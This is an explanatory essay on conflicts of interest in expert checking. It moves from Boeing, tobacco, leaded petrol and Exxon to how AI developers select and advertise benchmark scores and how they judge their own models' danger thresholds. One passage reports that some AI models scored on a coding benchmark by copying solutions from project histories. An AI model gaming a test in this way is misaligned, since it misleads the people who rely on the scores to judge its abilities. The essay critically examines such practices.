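Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar fault in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

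Capture is only part of the explanation. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and a company can deceive even a fully independent regulator. But the committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected, which is closer to the usual meaning of capture.

Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it and set penalties for companies that interfered with those employees. The case for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers, like the battery's designers, know the product best. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* makes a similar point about finance, where firms know more than their regulators and the rules work only if the two deal closely with each other. Checking was easier in Gujarat, because an engineering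 college with standard equipment could measure a plant's pollution as well as the auditor.

### When reputation keeps a paid checker honest

Outsiders who can't judge a product may still be able to judge its checker. A laboratory that certifies dangerous batteries will eventually lose the public's trust, and its certificates will then be worth nothing to its clients. Suppose it gains $50,000 by passing an unsafe battery and would lose $1 million in future business if the public found out. Passing the battery would then lose the laboratory money on average if the chance of exposure is above 5%.

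Reputation can keep a checker honest only if mistakes come to light while the checker still has business to lose, and people can trace them to the checker. In Gujarat neither happened much, because pollution varies from day to day and the Board barely looked at the reports. Even so, Duflo and colleagues say they found some evidence in other work that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more there. They also think reputation works better when there are only a few large checkers, but that American experience shows even this is not always enough without public oversight.

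People may also punish the client instead of the checker. Mählmann found that investors paid less for bonds from companies that had long relationships with their rating agency. The investors seem to have partly corrected for the generous ratings, but this costs the agency nothing unless its clients leave.

Finally, for the check to work, the people who rely on it have to want the truth, and sometimes they don't. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) studied Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Regulations require some investors to set aside more capital for bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating let them hold a riskier, better-paying bond without setting aside the extra capital.

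## How interested parties shape what the public believes

An industry doesn't need to win over the experts if it can persuade the public that the experts disagree. Most people can't check the evidence on cigarettes or petrol themselves, so they judge it partly by whether the experts seem to agree.

### Why doubt is enough

Suppose a smoker enjoys cigarettes and will quit only if she is at least 80% sure that they cause cancer, or odds of 4 to 1. The evidence should make her 95% sure, or odds of 19 to 1. To make her 95% sure that cigarettes are safe, a tobacco company would have to reverse those odds, which means dividing them by 361. To keep her smoking, it only has to divide them by about five, which brings them below 4 to 1. If each doctor who expresses doubt halves her odds, three doctors are enough to keep her smoking, but it would take nine to convince her that cigarettes are safe.

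Doubt about whether smoking is harmful helps tobacco companies because smokers keep smoking unless they are nearly certain that it harms them. Lawmakers who want proof of harm before they regulate also leave cigarettes on sale. If tobacco companies had to prove that their products were safe before selling them, as drug companies do, doubt would keep cigarettes off the market.

News coverage can create doubt without anyone saying anything false. If 95 out of 100 specialists agree and a television programme invites one from each side, viewers see an even split.

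### The tobacco companies' campaign

Leaks and lawsuits exposed the tobacco industry's files, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million of its documents. In a 1969 document, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson considered using its advertisements to answer its critics. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with what the public already knew about smoking and disease. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes another of the author's aims, "establishing a controversy". SourceWatch also quotes a 1972 memo in which Fred Panzer, a publicist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, described its strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

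The campaign began soon after strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. In 1954 the six major American manufacturers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which offered lucrative work to scientists willing to cast doubt on that evidence, according to CSTS's *Blowing Smoke*. The committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist who already thought that cancer was largely hereditary. His appointment looks like industrial selection, since the industry didn't have to change his mind. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses internal documents to examine how the industry's lawyers helped choose which outside research it paid for. Their involvement suggests that the industry had some aim other than finding out whether cigarettes are dangerous.

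The tobacco industry also kept demanding more certainty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes how tobacco companies supported research organisations that would call for further studies, while the companies' own research confirmed the harm. Studies of smokers can show that they get lung cancer far more often than other people, but not which individual's tumour came from cigarettes, so a company that demands proof of individual cases can keep demanding it indefinitely.

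In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the tobacco industry pressed editors and broadcasters to give its side equal treatment. In 1968 an executive at Hill & Knowlton, one of the industry's public relations firms, recommended headlines that emphasized "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!" (ColdType, 2017).

The people running the campaign probably doubted the dangers of smoking less than the public did. In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote a memo about the damage the Surgeon General's coming report on smoking might do to the industry. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as evidence that top executives already knew about the dangers.

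It is hard to say how many people smoked for longer because of this, since nicotine is addictive and the documents show only what the companies intended. The effect on regulation is easier to see. When Congress required a warning on cigarette packets, the companies lobbied successfully for a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". They also fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. Decades later, when sick smokers sued, the industry claimed that everyone had always known smoking was bad for them, as the historian Robert Proctor explains in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). That claim is hard to reconcile with the large amount of money the companies had spent on making the public doubt the danger.

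Some scientists helped industry for reasons other than money. Oreskes and Conway describe a few eminent physicists, among them Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Seitz helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute research money and later disputed the evidence for global warming. Oreskes and Conway think he and his allies acted mainly out of a Cold War hostility to government regulation. If so, they are another example of industrial selection.

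### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the US Surgeon General called a conference the next year to discuss whether it was safe. Robert Kehoe, a doctor at the University of Cincinnati, advised the additive's manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation. He argued that the industry would give up leaded petrol if someone showed that it harmed the public, but shouldn't have to on suspicion alone.

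Critics of lead had to prove that small doses harmed the public, which would take years of measurements and a good laboratory. Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont paid for the leading laboratory, and Kehoe ran it. The demand for proof sounds reasonable, since scientists ask each other for data all the time, but the industry had most of the money for research. Kehoe remained the leading American authority on lead for about four decades.

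Kehoe found lead in everybody he tested, including villagers in rural Mexico who had little contact with cars. He concluded that the body could cope with some lead, and that it did no harm below about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. (American health officials now treat 3.5 micrograms as high for a child.) But the villagers weren't a fair comparison group, because they ate from lead-glazed pottery.

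Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in rocks and meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out, which also let him measure the tiny amounts of lead in places that industry had barely touched. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead, whereas Kehoe had assumed that common levels were natural.

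The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the average American's blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. Patterson had no stake in the additive, but independence alone would not have enabled him to determine the natural level of lead. He also had a better instrument than Kehoe's other critics.

Kehoe may well have believed what he said. If so, he was much like the man in Sinclair's sentence, since his salary depended on a particular answer. But the rule about who had the burden of proof would have protected the industry even if Kehoe had private doubts.

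### What Exxon's scientists knew

Scientists employed by the oil company Exxon predicted global warming accurately. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), compared all 16 known projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Twelve of the projections came from models that the scientists had built or run themselves.

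Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 projections that academic and government scientists published over roughly the same period. Ten of Exxon's 16 projections were statistically consistent with the warming that followed, and 12 were consistent after an adjustment for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases. Some of the 16 were high and low scenarios from the same graph. When Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table once, 10 out of 12 were consistent without the adjustment. These different counts produce the study's headline range of 63% to 83%. The range is the share of projections that were consistent with the observed warming. Bommasani and colleagues report it as "63%-83% accuracy", but it doesn't measure how close the projections came.

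The company's public statements were very different. An internal memo from 1988 recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Its scientists had not been especially uncertain. The margin of error on their average projection was 21%, compared with 16% for the independent scientists, and was small enough to rule out no warming from burning fossil fuels. They had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around the year 2000. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, although a projection Exxon's scientists made in 1982 implied a difference of 1.3°C.

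Exxon's scientists understood the problem as well as anyone did, even though the company paid their salaries, so this isn't the failure of understanding that Sinclair described. The failure came later, in what the company told everyone else, and it resembles Abie's editorials in Sinclair's play. As with the battery engineer who lied, the remedy would have been access to the company's files.

It is harder to tell what the executives believed. The scientists briefed them, but that doesn't show what they believed twenty years later, and Raymond may have convinced himself of the doubts he expressed. Exxon also published some of its science, since five of the 12 documents containing the projections were peer-reviewed papers. Few voters read such papers, so the company could publish accurate research and still benefit from public doubt.

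The researchers have commitments of their own. Two of them had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil company shares, and Supran and colleagues had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund. These commitments matter much less for the numbers than for the claims about the company's intentions, because anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

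### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Most rules on conflicts of interest rely on the idea that people can discount what an expert tells them if they know the expert has a stake. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this idea with jars of coins.

The participants were 147 students, split into advisers and estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's written suggestion, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only half of their estimators were told about this incentive.

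Cain gives the figures in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who benefited from accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. The advisers also wrote down what they privately thought each jar was worth and could earn money for getting it right. Those with a hidden conflict inflated their private estimates by $3.32, and those with a disclosed conflict by more than $7.

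Disclosure therefore raised the advice by about $4, and estimators needed to subtract that much more to be no worse off than before, but they didn't subtract enough. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators earned less when they knew about the conflict than when they didn't, and that advisers earned more.

One explanation is that advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. Participants in a later study did judge biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say. The evidence for this is more mixed, since some advisers responded to disclosure by holding back. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports these follow-ups and an experiment on house prices in Pittsburgh, in which disclosure again left the estimators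 with less money.

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions, such as what the population of the United States is, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up, some that the person was trying to push it down, and some that the suggestion was random. Their answers moved towards the suggestion, and the warnings made no clear difference.

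Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, people chose between two die rolls, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers got a prize of their own only if the person chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of people followed the advice if the adviser didn't mention his own prize, and 81% did if he disclosed it, even though they trusted the advice less. People reported feeling pressure to help the adviser and discomfort about seeming to accuse him of dishonesty.

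### When disclosure helps

People felt less pressure to comply when someone other than the adviser warned them privately. They also followed bad advice less often if they could decide in private or had time to think. Someone reading a newspaper alone already has both advantages, so the die-roll result probably matters more for advice from doctors and financial advisers than for public debate.

A second opinion can also help, but only under demanding conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they heard from an unconflicted one at the same time, knew which was which, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Tobacco's critics could rarely create such conditions for the public.

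Other researchers have had better results with disclosure. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and their listeners learned the true values afterwards. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could penalise bad advice. But Deck and Tracy, who also studied advisers with a reputation to protect, conclude in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

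Cain and Banker object in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that the successful experiments made lying too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value to within a narrow range, so listeners could later see that some of the advice had been deliberately false. Real advisers often believe what they say, and nobody can prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but Church and Kuang concede much the same point about their study, in which a listener's request automatically triggered a penalty for bad advice.

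The historical cases support this objection. Disclosure would have been most useful against Exxon's public statements, because the company's own files could show that they were misleading. It would have been less useful against Kehoe's advice, because his links to the industry were already known and the advice was plausible on the evidence available. Even listeners who wanted to discount it could not have known by how much.

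### AI developers as advocates

Bommasani and colleagues use the examples of the tobacco and oil industries to argue that California should draw on AI developers' expertise but have outsiders verify their claims. They say they aren't accusing AI companies of the same motives, and they note that many of these companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. The comparison is also imperfect because an AI developer, unlike a cigarette company, might gain by exaggerating the power of its product.

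One dispute does resemble the older cases. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, amid complaints that the company had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to jobs. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. A spokesman said the team did rigorous work on both benefits and disruptions and that its scope had grown. Outsiders can't settle the dispute by reading the team's papers, because the complaint is about unpublished work.

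AI money has also gone into elections, mostly through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, whose backers include the AI developer Anthropic, wants stricter rules. They disagree mainly about whether a single federal system should override state AI laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In the 2026 midterm elections, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

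The donors defend their donations as a contribution to policy. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes Zac Moffatt, a strategist for Leading the Future, as saying in September that the country could keep its lead by embracing innovation and "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities". Neither his group nor OpenAI immediately answered the outlet's questions after the election. Anthropic, which announced a $20 million donation in February 2026, argued that the rules it wants would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. The argument has some merit, but strict rules can also burden smaller rivals more than established firms, and a reputation for caution can attract customers.

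Brockman's donations are personal, so they aren't direct evidence of OpenAI's policy. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns. He withdrew from a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network in September, according to a New York Times report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

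The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. His side spent more, so the industry's money does not fully explain his defeat. Leading the Future had 41 of its 48 candidates elected, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Its network and an allied committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. Graham lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

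Voters often couldn't tell who was paying. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, and that the campaign for tougher rules has transparency problems too. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

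None of this seems to have made the public like AI. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But a donor can influence the law without changing voters' minds. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of supporting any AI regulation. If she is right, the effect would show up in the bills that legislators decide not to introduce, which opinion polls don't measure.

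## How AI developers measure and advertise what their models can do

AI developers also influence opinion through the test scores they publish with each new model. Customers, investors and journalists use these scores to decide which company is ahead, and by late 2026 a lot of money depended on their judgements.

### What the developers stand to gain

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. After the first trades it was worth around $2 trillion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. But it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains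 since*, 2026). That equals 13 years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate, so the company needs to keep growing fast.

Its employees have a personal stake too. They could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, but most shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An engineer with $2 million of shares could therefore sell $200,000 worth that day, but the value of the rest would still depend on the share price while she continued testing models.

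EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors showed less interest in OpenAI than the company expected. OpenAI now seeks up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

Developers benefit from high scores for ability, which attract customers and investors, and from low estimates of danger, which let them release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions. These two interests sometimes conflict. For example, OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but also states that the model has reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber risk.

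Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised after the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but the participants in the courtroom experiments favoured their own side even though they meant to be fair.

### The choices inside a score

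A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. The score depends on many choices the developer makes before publishing it, although it looks like a measurement of the model alone. Astra's September 2026 launch page illustrates most of these choices.

OpenAI chose which tests to include. The page has 40 rows of results, and eight of them come from tests labelled "internal". Astra comes first in all eight, although four compare it only with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It trails a rival in five of the other 32 rows. OpenAI printed those five results, but the page's introduction mentions only scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100%. Models are less likely to have seen the questions in internal tests during training, but outsiders can't repeat these tests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, two Stanford researchers found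 that Astra's system card, the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results, didn't give the number of questions in the internal hallucination test.

The developer also chooses the settings for the test. Astra can spend more or less effort reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI reports its highest score across all effort levels. On FrontierCode, a coding test, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions similar to those in its coding product, including one to avoid creating too many test files. OpenAI says it did not tune these instructions to the test. Astra still finished just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

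The number of attempts can matter even more. On a test that involves working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the four answers is right.

Developers sometimes test one version of a model and release another. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on a popular leaderboard, and users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. Meta had submitted a version "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Customers can try a model themselves, which limits how far a developer can exaggerate, but by then the launch has already made the news.

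Finally, the developer decides which rival results to print. OpenAI's page includes three tests of computer use but has no scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on any of them. Perhaps nobody had run those tests on Fable 5.1, but a reader can't tell whether that is why the scores are missing.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that some of the scores also changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. According to The Next Web, the changes mostly favoured Astra, but three of the six it describes improved other models' scores. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. That is a reasonable explanation for the changes, but it also means that many of the leads on the page are too small to be very informative. For example, Astra beats Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash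 by 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test.

### Picking the best of 27

When scores are noisy, a developer can make its model look better than it is by testing many versions and publishing the best result. Suppose it has 27 equally good versions, and each one's score is its true ability plus some luck, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of two scores will be 0.56σ too high, the best of ten 1.5σ, and the best of 27 about 2σ. The published score is inflated even though the developer reports it accurately, and it would probably fall if someone tested the model again on new questions.

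*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, then the best-known leaderboard. Visitors to the site type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, while Google had tested ten and academic laboratories none.

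To see how much luck mattered, researchers secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation of a score is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above the model's true level.

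Real versions of a model differ, but they tend to get the same questions right on a fixed test. They therefore share much of their luck, and the developer gains less by picking the one with the best score. If the versions' scores have a correlation of ρ, the average boost is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use 0.56 as one plausible correlation, which would cut the boost from 2σ to 1.3σ. They calculate that a leaderboard should treat 27 related versions as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

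Ordinary noise is often a bigger problem than hidden selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models from different developers on another leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to show that it was better, even assuming no developer had tested versions privately.

### The leaderboard's reply

Chatbot Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta and many other developers test models before release, but denied that developers could report their best private result: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly". The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes this reply, objects that a company can still test dozens of models, release the winner and withdraw the rest, which he calls an incentive to game the system.

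Luck inflates the published score much less if the site counts only votes cast after the release. The developer still gains from picking a version that voters really prefer, but that version may not be better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the site, its success rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

The site also disputed several numbers. Arena's *Our response* rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points or more to a score. Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of this boost, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. More versions can't produce a smaller boost, so neither figure is reliable.

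Another dispute is mostly about definitions. Arena complains that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, and says the true figure was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the site's data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models that anyone can download but whose makers keep other parts private. Together these come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues also have a stake. Several work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model to too few voters. They disclose this, and reporting only the best of several scores inflates the result regardless of their stake. They want the site to publish the score of every version a developer tests, which would make poor results harder to hide, as registration did for drug trials.

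### Who paid for FrontierMath

A developer can also fund the creation of a test. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Fortune (2025) later reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch to keep the funding secret until the day of the announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding.

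Epoch also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. A developer could keep that promise and still benefit, for example by trying several versions or settings on the problems and reporting the best score. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but because it disclosed its role so late, readers of the 25% figure didn't know to ask whether it had.

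The o3 model that OpenAI released the following April scored about 10% in an independent test by Epoch, lower than OpenAI's original score, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Customers therefore couldn't buy what the company had advertised. The original score may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had used more computing power for it and had since changed the model.

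### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In a more recent case, a model's score depended on what it could remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its creator, the ARC Prize foundation, tested Astra with two versions of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with the other harness, which used OpenAI's own memory features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions.

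Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize published both scores on launch day and explained that only the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. It also said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. But Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "welcome to the AGI era", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

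OpenAI's launch page gives only the 99.9%, next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Many news reports repeated the comparison, including one by The Next Web, which later corrected its report.

OpenAI has a good argument for using its own harness. It explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official software discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. With the settings OpenAI uses in its products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. For someone who plans to use Astra in those products, the 99.9% is more relevant than the 62.7%.

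But this is also why 99.9% and 7.8% shouldn't be compared directly. If the same settings would triple Sol's score on the private games too, it would be fairer to compare 99.9% with about 22%. Rivals' models can also benefit from a better harness. The Next Web reports that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. On the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still eight times Sol's score, so OpenAI had an impressive result to advertise without the mismatched comparison.

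### Which tests get a second look

OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 software because Sol's low scores had puzzled it. People scrutinise unwelcome results more closely, as the coffee drinkers did with the caffeine study. They may find real faults by doing so, but errors in their favour are likely to go uncorrected.

Suppose a model's correct score is 60% on each of ten tests, but faults raise five of the scores to 66% and lower the other five to 54%. The average is still 60%. If the developer investigates and corrects only the low scores, the average rises to 63%, even though every correction was justified.

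OpenAI's treatment of a coding test called SWE-bench Pro invites this suspicion. In February 2026 it recommended the test to other developers. On 8 July it withdrew the recommendation, and the next day it released Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

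The timing looks convenient, but others had also found serious problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, partly because some tests required exact names that the instructions didn't give. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

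OpenAI has also rejected a test, SWE-bench Verified, for making models look too good, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Models did better on SWE-bench Verified if they had seen the problems during training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that rising scores no longer reflected real improvements in ability. So the company doesn't look only for faults that make its models look worse. Finding out whether it looks harder for those faults would require a list of every benchmark it has audited and how its models were scoring at the time.

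### What an independent rerun can show

If outsiders repeat a test and get a lower score than the developer did, the developer may have exaggerated. But the outsiders may also have used a different harness, a different version of the model or fewer attempts, or one side may have been lucky. Readers can't tell from a single discrepancy which explanation is right unless both sides publish their settings.

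Outsiders sometimes confirm developers' scores. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's published score for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Such matches rarely make the news, so a collection of press reports will exaggerate how often outsiders fail to reproduce developers' scores, much as journals exaggerated how often antidepressants worked.

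A developer can also report its scores accurately and still give a misleading impression. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Astra scored 61 points on it, the same as Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI includes almost exactly these figures in a table on its launch page, but introduces Astra on the same page as the world's most intelligent model.

To find out whether developers' scores are generally too high, someone would have to choose a large sample of published scores before knowing the rerun results, then repeat each test with the developer's own settings. If the original scores were unbiased, reruns should come out higher about as often as lower, and 15 or more of 20 would come out lower only about 2% of the time. Such a result would not prove dishonesty, because publishing the best score at any effort level would be enough to produce it.

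## How AI developers judge whether their own models are dangerous

AI developers publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to apply stronger safeguards or conduct further review. Setting a threshold before testing a model leaves less room to explain away a bad result. But the developer also chooses the threshold, designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and it can revise the policy later.

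### From a threshold to a verdict

Anthropic's threshold for AI-automated research shows how much judgement it takes to decide whether a model is dangerous. The company uses its models to help build their successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, Anthropic has less and less time to check that a model is safe before using it to build the next one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. These precautions take time and money, so the company benefits if it concludes that its models have not yet reached the threshold.

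The line is less precise than it sounds. Someone has to decide what counts as a year of progress, which past years to use for comparison, and how much of any speed-up to credit to AI rather than to extra staff, data or computing power.

Designing useful tests gets harder as models improve. A model that fails a set of research tasks probably can't automate research. But once a model passes nearly all of them, the developer can only call the risk low by arguing that real research requires something the tests leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Without useful tests, a company has to rely more on evidence it can interpret in more than one way, such as its employees' opinions.

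The company then decides for itself whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. The blogger also complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections in the report but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

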